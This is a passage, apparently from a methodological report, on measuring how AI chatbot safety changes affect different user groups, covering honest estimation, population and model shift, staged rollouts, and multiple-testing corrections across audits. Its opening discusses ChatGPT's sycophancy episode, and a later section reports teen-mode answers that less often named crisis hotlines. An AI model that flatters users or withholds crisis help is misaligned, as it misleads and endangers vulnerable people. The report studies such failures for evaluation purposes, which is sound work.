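A provider that has kept the conversations from both versions can measure the missing outcome later by having them graded for sycophancy, provided it develops the grading rule on the partition sample only. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases, so people who had memory switched on before the test would be an obvious group to name in advance. But the provider can't tell from the conversations whether someone acted on bad advice after closing the app.

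After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let qualitative concerns block a launch. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early. Volunteers may notice faults that nobody thought to measure, but they choose to take part, so their reactions can't replace a comparison between randomly assigned users.

### Keeping a safeguard from 15 million people

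In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm to stop showing users so much harmful content, but it kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. Olivia Carville of *Bloomberg Businessweek* revealed this in August 2026, drawing on a confidential TikTok document that a court had sealed. The test ran for up to a year, according to a summary of her report in The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*.

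The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, within a month of being randomly selected for the test. TikTok's reviewers later examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness but didn't break the company's rules, and that almost 10% did break them. The safeguard was meant to prevent this kind of exposure. Measuring its average effect would require comparing the two groups, and the public reports contain no results from such a comparison.

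A company that keeps a control group for months can detect effects that a short test misses. Users may take weeks to lose interest in a safer feed, and harm from repeated exposure may build up slowly. A longer test also records more rare events. The company can see whether an early benefit lasts, and for which users.

TikTok's stated reason for the decision was narrower. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the document, which described the decision as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and finding out how the change affected daily use of the app and other key measures. The document recommended cutting the control group to below 1% of users and the test to seven days, and noted that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million people without the update.

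A control group of 15 million people was larger than needed to measure engagement. If half of all users are active on a given day, a group of that size can detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points with 80% power, while a group of 1.8 million can detect a change of about 0.1 points.

A large control group is more valuable for studying rare harms in small groups. For an outcome that affects 0.15% of users, in a subgroup with 1% of users, the larger control group could detect a change of about a fifth in the rate, while the smaller one could detect only a change of more than half. Evaluators who want to know whom a safeguard protects therefore have a reason to withhold it from more people, which makes the ethical problem worse.

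Once a company has good reason to think that a change prevents serious harm, it exposes the control group to that harm to gain information. In a US Senate letter (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but object that TikTok did not disclose the control group, included minors in it and seemed preoccupied with engagement. They also ask for the complete results, including any differences between the two groups. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that the control group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok calls the test routine, says it has since refined its methods, and describes itself as "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users".

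The objection is weaker for Nextdoor's control groups. They also saw offensive content that the company could have hidden, but the likely harm was smaller and it was uncertain whether the filter would help. Yale's ethics board approved the two Nextdoor studies in May 2023 and October 2024, after the company had enrolled the members. Excluding minors protects them during a test, but leaves the company without evidence of how the change affects them. A provider can limit the harm by giving everyone the safeguard within a few weeks, in random order, and by stopping early if the unprotected users fare worse, but then it can't measure slow effects.

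To test a chatbot's refusal policy by experiment, a provider would have to answer some risky requests on purpose. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, proposes using existing logs instead. A language model's answers vary by chance, so the same model may refuse one user's request and comply with a nearly identical request from another. He compares whether the two users send another message. In seven of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. He found no clear effect in the other six.

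The 17-point estimate is the most extreme of the 13, so it is probably somewhat too high. Kireyev also has to assume that his measures of a prompt's content and risk capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's reaction. Users who continue also don't necessarily benefit. In one dataset, people seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users repeating the refused request.

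### Testing a launch with simulated teenagers

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, filters and settings that ChatGPT applies to accounts it classifies as belonging to teenagers. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the advocacy group Common Sense Media used testers posing as teenagers rather than real users. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

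Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. The testers sent these prompts in both periods from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that offered any resource fell from 77% to 74%. The share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

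Unlike the versions in an A/B test, the two versions here ran one after the other, so

change in the answers = effect of the teen mode + effect of everything else that changed.

The institute warns that its results can't separate the effect of the teen mode from that of any change to the underlying model between July and late September. It could have checked this by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods. If hotline mentions in replies to those accounts had fallen by 8 points, and model changes affected both kinds of account alike, the teen mode would explain only 2 points of the 10-point fall.

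With simulated users, testers can send both versions the same prompts, so differences between users can't distort the comparison. They can also send hundreds of crisis messages without withholding a safeguard from any teenager, whereas an A/B test needs tens of thousands of users to observe a few dozen rare cases. However, the testers measured only what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to people who read it.

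The groups in this test are topics rather than kinds of user, and the changes differed greatly between them.

| Topic of the prompt | Answers naming a hotline, before | Answers naming a hotline, after |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

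The institute singled out the first four topics after seeing the results, so their falls may be exaggerated. But luck can't explain the fall for depression. A share of 3% is only possible with at least 29 answers, so the 60-point fall has a standard error of less than 10 points if the answers are independent. The fall for mania would be much weaker evidence if it came from only a few prompts. With eight prompts, for example, it would be a change from two answers to none.

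Before a launch, testers need to send two sets of prompts to the old version, so that they can choose the worst topics using only one set and check them on the other. After the launch, they can still write as many new prompts about those topics as they like, but they can no longer send them to the old version.

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both sides could be right, because the Youth AI Safety Institute's average depends on how many prompts it wrote about each topic. If a quarter of real crisis conversations were about substance use and the rest about suicide and self-harm, the rates in the table would imply that hotline mentions rose from 67% to 72%. OpenAI's figure could also have risen simply because more teenagers used ChatGPT. The institute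 complains that OpenAI hasn't published safety data on individual features, which outsiders would need to check its claims.

The two sides also disagree about parental alerts. On more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start only about three hours after the accounts are linked. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation. If 12 accounts had been linked for long enough, we could be 95% confident that the true alert rate was below about 22%. With only six, the limit would be 39%. There were only four invented backstories, so both limits are too low if accounts with the same backstory tend to give the same result.

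### What AI developers have published

A limited search of published research found no study in which an AI developer used one part of its data to choose groups and another part to measure a safety change's effect on those groups. Such a study may exist, and developers may run these analyses privately.

An overall figure can hide harm to a small group. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. If such responses had been equally common in all groups before the update, then doubled in a group that made up 5% of the conversations and fell by 80% in the rest, the overall reduction would still have been 71%.

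Of the four cases, only the Nextdoor trials have public results for different groups of real users, and Nextdoor is not a chatbot. Public results therefore can't show how often honest estimation would overturn an AI developer's claim about who a safety change helped or harmed.

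## Does the estimate still hold after the users or the model change?

Honest estimation splits the users at random, so both halves of the data come from the same weeks, the same mix of users and the same version of the model. If the halves agree, the result is probably not due to chance, but their agreement is no evidence about next year's users, because neither half includes them.

Suppose a provider's causal tree finds a leaf of people who write in Portuguese, with 5,000 of them on each policy in the estimation sample. The new policy lowers the share of users with a harmful conversation by 4 percentage points among those under 35 and raises it by 2 points among older ones, but the tree didn't cut on age. During the test, 70% of the leaf is under 35, so the average effect is

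0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 2 = −2.2 points.

Later, the chatbot becomes popular with older people, and only 30% of the leaf is under 35. The average effect is now

0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 2 = +0.2 points.

The policy no longer protects this leaf on average, although its effects on people under 35 and people over 35 have not changed. With a standard error of 0.6 points, a typical honest interval from the test would run from −3.4 to −1.0. That interval is good for the users in the test, but it excludes the later effect. Population shift is a change in who uses a system, or how they use it, between the test and the time a claim is applied.

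### Reweighting to a new mix of users

If the provider knows its users' ages, it can correct the estimate without a new test. Let τ̂ₖ be the estimated effect among users of kind k in the leaf, pₖ that kind's share of the leaf during the test, and qₖ its share now. The corrected estimate is

τ̂_now(ℓ) = Σₖ qₖ τ̂ₖ,

which amounts to giving each user in the test a weight of qₖ/pₖ. Here every user under 35 counts as 0.43 of a user and every older one as 2.33.

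Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate now depends mostly on the 30% of test users who were older. If outcomes vary equally in both age groups, reweighting multiplies the variance by Σ qₖ²/pₖ, which is 1.76 here, so the standard error rises from 0.6 to 0.8 points. The increase is much larger when a group that was rare in the test becomes common. If a group grows from 1% of the leaf to 20%, the standard error more than doubles. If the test included nobody from the group, pₖ is zero and the formula is undefined. A provider that launches in a new country therefore can't use reweighting to estimate the effect on people there unless it assumes that they respond like some group it has already tested.

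Reweighting also fails if the provider doesn't record the characteristic that matters. If the policy harms people who ask a chatbot about symptoms because they can't afford a doctor, the provider could match its new users' ages and countries perfectly and still get the wrong answer, because it doesn't know how many of them are in that position. Evaluators also need to choose the characteristics for reweighting before they open the estimation sample, for the same reason they freeze the tree.

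### How quickly do a chatbot's users change?

ChatGPT's user base has changed a lot in a short time. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified as typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), over half of active users mainly used a language other than English by June 2026, and relative growth since 2023 had been fastest in Africa and Asia. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 increased their share of messages in nearly every country over the past year, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia.

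Shifts of this size would shrink the estimated benefit in the Portuguese example but wouldn't reverse it within a year. The two age groups' effects differ by 6 points, so each 10-point shift in the age mix moves the average effect by 0.6 points. The benefit disappears only when the share of younger users falls from 70% to a third, which would take more than three years at 10 points a year. A launch in a new country, a free plan or a contract with a school system could change the age mix in a small leaf much faster.

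Outside auditors could use public figures like these as the new shares, but the units have to match. OpenAI's age figures are shares of messages from people who reported their age, while the example's estimate is an average over users. If older people send more messages each, their share of messages overstates their share of users. The latest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, so auditors can't use it to find the mix of users in a company's or a school's deployment.

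### When the same users respond differently

Reweighting assumes that each kind of user still responds as in the test. If τₖ is the effect on kind k during the test and τₖ′ the effect now, the total change in the leaf's effect is

Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) τₖ + Σₖ qₖ (τₖ′ − τₖ).

Reweighting corrects only the first sum, which is 2.4 points in the example. Suppose the younger users have meanwhile learned to reword refused requests, and the policy now lowers their rate of harmful conversations by 1 point instead of 4. The second sum adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points, so the policy now raises the leaf's rate by 1.1 points.

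Users may react strongly to a new warning and ignore it a month later, which experimenters call a novelty effect. They may also learn what the chatbot will and won't answer, find workarounds, or use it more. OpenAI's June data show that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If each user has 15 conversations in the test period instead of ten, and each conversation carries the same independent risk as before, the share of users with at least one harmful conversation rises from 10% to 14.6%. A policy that prevents a fifth of harmful conversations would then lower that share by 2.7 percentage points instead of 1.9, even though the fraction it prevents hasn't changed.

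A provider can tell learning apart from other changes by starting the policy at different times for different users. It randomly divides users into three groups. One gets the new policy at once, another gets it eight weeks later, and the rest stay on the old policy throughout. Suppose it gets the following results, compared with the users on the old policy in the same week.

| Group | Effect in week 1 | Effect in week 9 |
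|---|---|---|
| Started in week 1 | −4 points | −1 point |
| Started in week 9 | – | −3 points |

In week 9, both groups use the same model and differ only in their experience with the policy. Experience therefore accounts for 2 points of the lost benefit. The remaining point is the difference between newcomers to the policy in week 1 and newcomers in week 9, so it comes from something else that changed in those eight weeks, such as the model or the season. The comparison has to include everyone assigned to each group, even people who have stopped using the chatbot. It will understate the effect of experience if users in the later group have learned workarounds from friends.

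### When the model changes

The effect of a safety change depends on the model, which the provider may replace several times a year. A system prompt that made one version refuse dangerous requests may have no effect on the next version if it already refuses them, or may make it refuse harmless requests too.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for experiments that give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of others. The guidelines weren't written for safety changes, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. But many of the problems it lists also arise in A/B tests of a chatbot. For example, a provider may update the model during a study without announcing it. The paper recommends pinning the model version, which means keeping the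 same version from start to finish.

If the provider can't avoid an update, it can apply it to both policies at the same time, which keeps the comparison fair within each period. But if the policy lowers harm by 4 points before the update and does nothing afterwards, a test with equal numbers of users before and after will show a 2-point benefit, which is wrong for both versions of the model. The evaluators need to report the two periods separately, even though this makes the standard error for each about 1.4 times as large as for the combined estimate. If the update reaches only the users on the new policy, the evaluators can't separate its effect from the policy's.

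Pinning the model version keeps it from changing during the test, but doesn't make the result apply to later versions. Evaluators can send the same prompts to the old and new versions to see whether the policy still changes the answers in the same way. If it doesn't, they can no longer use the old estimate. Even if it does, they still need a new test to learn whether users respond as before.

The guidelines also warn about contaminated control groups, in which some people get the treatment when they shouldn't. In a chatbot test, someone on the old policy might have a second account on the new one. If a fifth of the control group is fully exposed to the new policy this way, a true effect of −4 points will appear as −3.2. Contamination can also create false differences between groups. Suppose the policy helps everyone equally, by 4 points, but 40% of younger people and only 5% of older people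 in the control group are fully exposed to it. The measured effects are then −2.4 and −3.8 points, and both halves of a random split will show this false difference. If more people open second accounts during the test, the policy's effect will also seem to fade.

### How a gradual rollout can reverse the result

Companies often release a change to a few users first in case it goes badly wrong. Yelp's *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (2021) describes a rollout that starts with 10% of users, then moves to 20% and eventually 50%. The early users usually differ from the later ones, because daily users are likely to turn up on the first day of a test. Pooling data from the whole rollout can then give a wrong estimate, even with millions of users.

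In the following example, 20,000 people start using the chatbot in each of two weeks. Those who start in week 1 are heavy users at higher risk. The provider applies the new policy to 10% of new users in week 1 and 50% in week 2, and the policy raises the rate of harmful conversations by one percentage point in both weeks.

| First use | Old policy: users | Old policy: harmful | New policy: users | New policy: harmful |
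|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 18,000 | 2,880 (16%) | 2,000 | 340 (17%) |
| Week 2 | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 10,000 | 500 (5%) |
| **Pooled** | **28,000** | **3,280 (11.7%)** | **12,000** | **840 (7.0%)** |

The policy caused harm in both weeks, but the pooled figures make it appear to reduce harm by 4.7 points. This happens because most users on the old policy came from the high-risk week, while most on the new policy came from the low-risk week. The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* reports that the paradox made it easy for experimenters at Microsoft to pick the wrong version during a rollout.

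Honest estimation doesn't help, because the imbalance is the same in both random halves. A causal tree that doesn't account for the rollout will tend to find the greatest "benefit" in the groups whose risk differs most between early and late arrivals. The same pattern will appear in the estimation sample, which may make the error look more credible.

The remedy is to compare the policies within each week and then average the differences, weighting each week by its share of all users. Here that gives the correct harm, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 point. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) recommends such a weighted average and describes a simulation of two million visitors to a fantasy football site. In the simulation, a new page worked better for frequent visitors but worse for infrequent ones, and worse overall. With 10% of visitors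 on the new page throughout, the experimenter correctly kept the old one. When the share rose to 50% halfway through, the pooled figures wrongly favoured the new page.

Using only data from the final stage of the rollout is simpler, but it can also fail because the people who first appear in that stage are disproportionately infrequent users. Automatic allocation has the same weakness. Unofficial Google Data Science also simulated an algorithm that keeps sending more visitors to whichever page seems to be winning. The algorithm usually ended with the wrong page, and in 267 of 300 simulations it produced fewer sign-ups than an ordinary A/B test.

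### Splitting by time, region or deployment

Evaluators can use the split itself to test for population shift by choosing groups on one month's data and measuring the effects in the next month's. If no user appears in both parts and the provider assigns policies at random in each month, the proof of honest estimation still applies, and the estimate is unbiased for the second month's users. Medical researchers also split by time. *Therapeutic target of high fresh frozen plasma to red blood cell ratio*, a study of transfusions after severe injuries, used patients from 2019 to 2021 to find the people who seemed to benefit most and patients from 2022 and 2023 to check the result.

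| Split | If the effect holds up, it probably isn't | It remains untested for |
|---|---|---|
| Random users | Luck in choosing the group | Any other time, place or model |
| Earlier and later weeks | Luck, or a novelty effect that had faded by the later weeks | Changes after the last week |
| Some countries and another country | Luck, or a peculiarity of the original countries | Countries in neither part |
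| One deployment and another, such as two companies | Luck, or a peculiarity of one company's staff or system prompt | Other companies |

A split by time or place is harder to interpret when the effect doesn't replicate. If a group shows 4 points of harm in March and none in April, the March result may have been luck, the users may have changed, or the provider may have updated the model. A random estimation sample from March helps to separate luck from the other two explanations. If the harm is missing from that sample too, the March result was probably luck. If the harm appears in that sample but not in April, something probably changed between the two months.

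Comparing estimates between months takes a lot of data. With 5,000 users on each policy in each month, the difference between two monthly estimates has a standard error of about 0.85 points, so evaluators can detect a change of 2.4 points with 80% power. That is just enough for the shift in the Portuguese example, and smaller shifts would need more users. As a general rule, according to the 2026 guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between two groups takes about four times as many people as testing the average effect. The same rule applies to comparing two months.

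Few providers have data from enough countries or companies to support a general claim. If a result learned in nine countries holds in a tenth, it is more believable for that country, but it may still fail in an eleventh. Repeating the test with a different country left out each time gives a better idea of how much the effect varies between countries.

### Groups learned in one medical trial and tested in another

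Medicine has pairs of large trials that tested similar treatments on different people. Checking an estimate from one trial against the other is a much harder test than checking it across two random halves of the same trial, and results so far are mixed.

The most encouraging case is a study of what oxygen level doctors should aim for in patients on ventilators. In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) used two trials, neither of which had found an average difference between lower and higher oxygen targets. They trained a model on 1,682 patients from PILOT, a trial at one American hospital, and applied it to the 965 patients of ICU-ROX, an earlier trial in 21 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. They then divided the ICU-ROX patients into thirds by predicted effect, without using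 those patients' outcomes.

| Prediction for ICU-ROX patients | Change in 28-day mortality with the lower target (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower target better | −6.1 | −16.5 to 4.3 |
| Little difference | +0.2 | −9.6 to 10.0 |
| Higher target better | +13.0 | 3.5 to 22.6 |

The effects fell in the predicted order, and the test for a difference between the thirds gave p = 0.02. This is impressive because the hospitals, years and exact oxygen targets differed between the trials. But it is only one result, its intervals are wide, and it wouldn't meet the threshold of 0.005 that the 2026 guidelines set for new causal claims about AI. When Buell and colleagues swapped the trials, training the model on ICU-ROX and testing it on PILOT, it did worse. They attribute this to the smaller training sample. They call for a new trial in which doctors use the predictions to set the targets.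 According to a later review, *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, data from larger oxygen trials should improve such models.

Edward, Josey and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous treatment effects of intensive glycemic control on major adverse cardiovascular events*, studied strict blood-sugar control in type 2 diabetes by combining 10,251 patients from the ACCORD trial with 1,791 from the VADT trial. They used causal forests to build a tree with eight subgroups. In one subgroup, about a tenth of the patients, strict control reduced heart attacks and strokes by 3.6 percentage points in ACCORD and 7.6 in VADT, and both intervals excluded zero. This is a weaker test of whether the effect carries over between trials, because outcomes from both trials helped to choose the subgroup. It would have been a clean test if they had grown the tree on ACCORD alone and measured the effects in VADT.

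The apparent harms were less consistent. In the combined data, two subgroups each had a rate of heart attacks and strokes 3.1 points higher under strict control, but neither showed a significant harm in both trials. For one subgroup, the interval in VADT, the smaller trial, ran from 6.9 points of benefit to 12.2 points of harm, so VADT could hardly have confirmed or refuted the harm.

Edward and colleagues also fitted a separate forest to each trial. The two forests' rankings of the patient characteristics agreed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.63. Some of this agreement may come from the method. Buell and colleagues point out that tree-based models favour characteristics with many possible values, such as age or blood pressure, because these offer more places to split the data. Two forests could therefore rank the same characteristics highly even if the treatment affected everyone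 equally.

The clearest example of estimates failing to hold comes from two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 20,000 patients each. In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tried 17 methods, including causal forests. They trained the methods on a random two thirds of a trial's patients and tested them on the rest, trained on European patients and tested on others, and trained on one trial and tested on the other. None of the methods was consistently reliable. The predictions failed even on random splits, so differences between the populations can't be the main explanation.

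There may have been little variation in aspirin's benefit for the methods to find. On average, aspirin reduced the share of patients who ended up dead or dependent by about 1.3 percentage points. A random third of one trial has roughly 3,200 patients on each treatment, so even the average effect in that third has a standard error of up to 1.2 points, and subgroup estimates are noisier. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting the predictions, but weaker evidence that aspirin helps everyone equally. It also gives chatbot providers a reason to check that a group's estimated effect holds up in a random split of the same data before they blame a failure elsewhere on a change in users.

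These three studies are too few to give a success rate, and chatbots may well be a harder case because a refusal policy may behave differently with each new model, while aspirin is the same drug in every trial. But a provider can run another test within weeks, while doctors may wait years for a second trial.

### Stating how far a claim reaches

The 2026 guidelines include a template for claims that names the people, the treatment, the outcome, the comparison and the period, and warns that anything beyond these needs more evidence. For the Portuguese leaf, a claim in this form might read:

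> The test ran for four weeks in March 2026 on a named model version. Among people who wrote mainly in Portuguese in the month before the test, assignment to the new refusal policy rather than the old one lowered the share who had a harmful conversation by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 3.4). Claims about other periods, model versions or mixes of users need further evidence.

This claim is much narrower than "the new policy protects Portuguese speakers", which an auditor might otherwise write. That broader claim would no longer be true once more than two thirds of the leaf was over 35. The provider can make the narrow claim more useful by publishing the effect in each age group and that group's share of the leaf, so that readers could update the estimate as the mix changes.

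## What happens when many audits examine the same system?

The provider of a widely used chatbot tests its own safety changes, and government institutes, universities, advocacy groups and journalists may each look for groups that those changes helped or harmed. Even if they all use honest estimation correctly, their combined results can mislead. Every valid test has some chance of a false finding, so more tests produce more false findings. If one audit's results guide the next, the estimation sample is no longer independent. Changes that a provider tests at the same time can also alter each other's effects.

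### Twelve honest audits and some false findings

Suppose 12 auditors, each with their own sample of users, test a policy that has no effect on any user. If each runs one valid test at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one reports a significant effect is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If each instead grows an honest tree with eight leaves, they produce 96 confidence intervals at the 95% level. On average, about five of these miss the true effect of zero, and the chance that none does is below 1%.

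Nobody has made a mistake here, and a reader who saw all 96 intervals could allow for the misses. But auditors, editors and journalists tend to publish the striking results. If each leaf has 1,250 users on each policy, its estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points. An unaffected leaf that reaches significance shows an average change of about 2.8 points in either direction, and the largest estimated harm among the 96 averages 3.0 points. Publishing only these results brings back the winner's curse, as re-selection within one tree does, although here no single person does the selecting.

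If the auditors all analyze data from the same users, they still get about five misses on average, but the misses tend to occur together. Suppose that, by chance, Portuguese-speaking users on the new policy had more harmful conversations than those on the old one. Several auditors may then isolate this group with their trees and report the same false harm. Agreement between such audits shows that the result doesn't depend on one auditor's method, but it is weak evidence that the result isn't due to chance.

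### How strict should a shared correction be?

A correction for multiple testing can limit the family-wise error rate (the chance of any false finding) or the false discovery rate (the expected share of findings that are false). For 96 tests, the Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate to 5% by lowering the p-value threshold to 0.05/96, or about 0.0005.

The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k × 0.05/96, and reports every result up to the last one that passes. The smallest p-value is compared with the Bonferroni threshold, but the twelfth only has to be below about 0.006. The threshold becomes more lenient as the number of strong results grows, because a few false findings make up a smaller share of a longer list.

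Suppose the policy raises the rate of harmful conversations by 4 points in 16 of the 96 leaves and has no effect in the other 80. These effects are approximate averages for separate samples of users.

| Correction | Harmed leaves found, out of 16 | False findings among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 4.0 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | 11.6 | 0.5 |
| Family-wise error rate of 5% | 7.1 | 0.04 |

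Without a correction, about a fifth of the findings are false. The family-wise correction removes nearly all of these but misses more than half of the harmed leaves. Each leaf would need about 2.1 times as many users to match the power of an uncorrected test.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use different multiple-testing corrections for certifying groups where a model performs adequately and flagging groups where it performs badly. They regard a false certificate as worse than a false flag, so they limit the family-wise error rate for certificates and the false discovery rate for flags. In safety testing, telling a group that a harmful policy is safe may leave its members exposed to harm, while a false flag mostly leads to an unnecessary follow-up study.

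For each group G they define a disparity,

ε(G) = E[ L | G ] − θ,

where L is a measure of the model's errors and θ is a target, such as the average for everyone. To certify many groups at once, they draw thousands of users with replacement from the audit data, recalculate every group's estimate, and record the largest movement among all the groups, scaled for group size. After repeating this many times, they set a margin that the largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions. Overlapping groups share users and tend to move together, so this margin can be narrower than Bonferroni's.

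The guarantee applies to large samples. In simulations with 100 observations, bounds with a nominal coverage of 90% were all correct in 81% to 84% of trials. With 1,600 observations, they were all correct in 88% to 91% of trials.

One paper tested the flagging method on COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people and about 50 groups defined by race, sex and age. (The paper gives both 48 and 58.) With a false discovery rate of 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of under-25s for a false positive rate at least five points above average. Earlier work had concentrated on race, but testing combinations of race, sex and age also revealed a pattern by age. On a different measure, how often people labelled high-risk did reoffend, the method flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

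If the list of possible groups is unlimited, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the audit data, growing a tree on one part and using the other to decide which leaves to flag. This is honest estimation followed by a false discovery correction. An evaluator of a safety change could use the transformed outcome from the causal tree literature as L, because its average is the treatment effect. Cherian and Candès prove that the method works when the groups don't overlap or when outcomes are only 0 or 1. The proof therefore covers the leaves of one tree, but not the combined leaves of 12 trees grown on the same users, because those leaves overlap and the transformed outcome has three possible values. Cherian and Candès expect the method to work beyond the cases they prove.

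Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, offer a much faster method that avoids resampling, and its coverage was closer to nominal in their simulations. But they certify a model as fair whenever the confidence interval contains zero. An auditor with little data gets wide intervals, so almost any model would pass. Cherian and Candès avoid this by certifying a group only when the data rule out a disparity beyond a chosen tolerance, as in the non-inferiority tests described earlier.

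### 518 comparisons of AI companions

A recent audit shows how much the choice of correction matters. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages into five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and the chatbots' answers into seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. They estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of answer in each state.

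Five states and seven types of answer make 35 combinations. The researchers compared these between 21 pairs of user groups, based on mental health, attachment to the chatbot, age, gender and the subject of conversation, which made 735 comparisons. They tested the 518 that had at least 20 turns in each group. If the groups had not differed, about 26 of these would have been significant at the 5% level by chance.

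Twelve differences of more than five percentage points remained significant after a false discovery correction across all 518 tests, and five met a stricter family-wise standard. Chu and colleagues write that only those five "warrant a confirmatory reading".

All five compare conversations on different subjects, and four of them concern messages in which the user was not vulnerable. For example, Character.AI unsurprisingly gave advice 46 points less often in personal conversations than in coding conversations. The more worrying results were among the seven that failed the stricter test. In one of them, GPT-4.1 asked users with high psychological risk 27 points fewer follow-up questions when their distress had an external cause. That result justifies a new study with more users, but it is weak evidence for a public claim about this group.

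The count of 518 also excludes some of the tests in the paper. Chu and colleagues corrected their comparisons between platforms, and their tests for changes over four weeks, as separate families. This is common and they state it openly, but it shows that researchers choose which tests to group together even within one study, and nobody makes that choice across 12 competing audits. A correction also can't show that these differences are effects of a safety change, because the audit had no random assignment and compared different people having different conversations.

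### Audits that arrive one after another

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but audits appear over months or years. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods that set a threshold for each new test from the results so far and don't need the total number of tests in advance.

The simplest method, alpha-spending, divides the permitted 5% among the tests in advance. If each test gets half of what remains, the first has a threshold of 0.025 and the twelfth has one of about 0.00001, so late auditors have almost no chance of finding anything. Alpha-investing is less strict. Each test uses up part of an error allowance, and each discovery restores some of it, because a longer list of findings can include more false ones at the same false discovery rate. A long run of tests that find nothing can still use up nearly the whole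 allowance.

These methods make a large difference when there are many tests. In 172,328 tests of how switching off a gene affected mice, alpha-spending gave 795 findings, and SAFFRON, a form of alpha-investing, gave 14,268. The gain is less certain with few tests. With seven treatments in a prostate cancer trial, uncorrected tests gave three findings, SAFFRON gave two, and LORD++, a related method, gave none and left a significance threshold of 0.0002 for the next treatment. Robertson and colleagues say the methods work best with more than 1,000 tests, far more than the number of audits most chatbots are likely to receive.

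Most of the guarantees also require independent tests. That condition can fail when researchers reuse data or when A/B tests draw on the same users, as *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) points out. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) develops methods that allow any kind of dependence between tests. These methods use e-values, measures of evidence that are never negative and average at most 1 if there is no effect. The probability of an e-value of 240 or more when there is no effect is therefore at most 1 in 240.

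In the basic method that they improve on, the t-th test is a discovery if its e-value is at least 1/α_t, with

α_t = δ γ_t (R + 1).

Here δ is the permitted false discovery rate, R is the number of discoveries so far, and the γ_t are fixed shares that add up to at most 1. With δ = 5% and equal shares for 12 audits, the first audit needs an e-value of at least 240 to count as a discovery. After two discoveries, the next audit needs at least 80. The new versions never make fewer discoveries than this rule and sometimes make more.

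Xu and colleagues mention AI agents that propose hypotheses, test them and propose more. An auditor with such an agent could run thousands of subgroup tests in a day, which makes a running correction more useful. But all these methods require each test to be valid by itself. If a test reuses the outcomes that suggested its hypothesis, no adjustment for dependence can make it valid.

### When one audit guides the next

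Suppose the provider in the running example shares one estimation sample of 20,000 users with all auditors, and the new policy again affects nobody. The sample loses its independence in a few steps.

1. Auditor A fixes the 20 subgroups without looking at the estimation sample and measures the effect in each. Every estimate is unbiased, with a standard error of 1.9 points.
2. A publishes all 20 estimates. By chance, about ten of them show some harm, although few if any are significant.
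3. Auditor B reads the report and thinks of a reason why these ten subgroups might have something in common. B defines them as one group of about 10,000 users.
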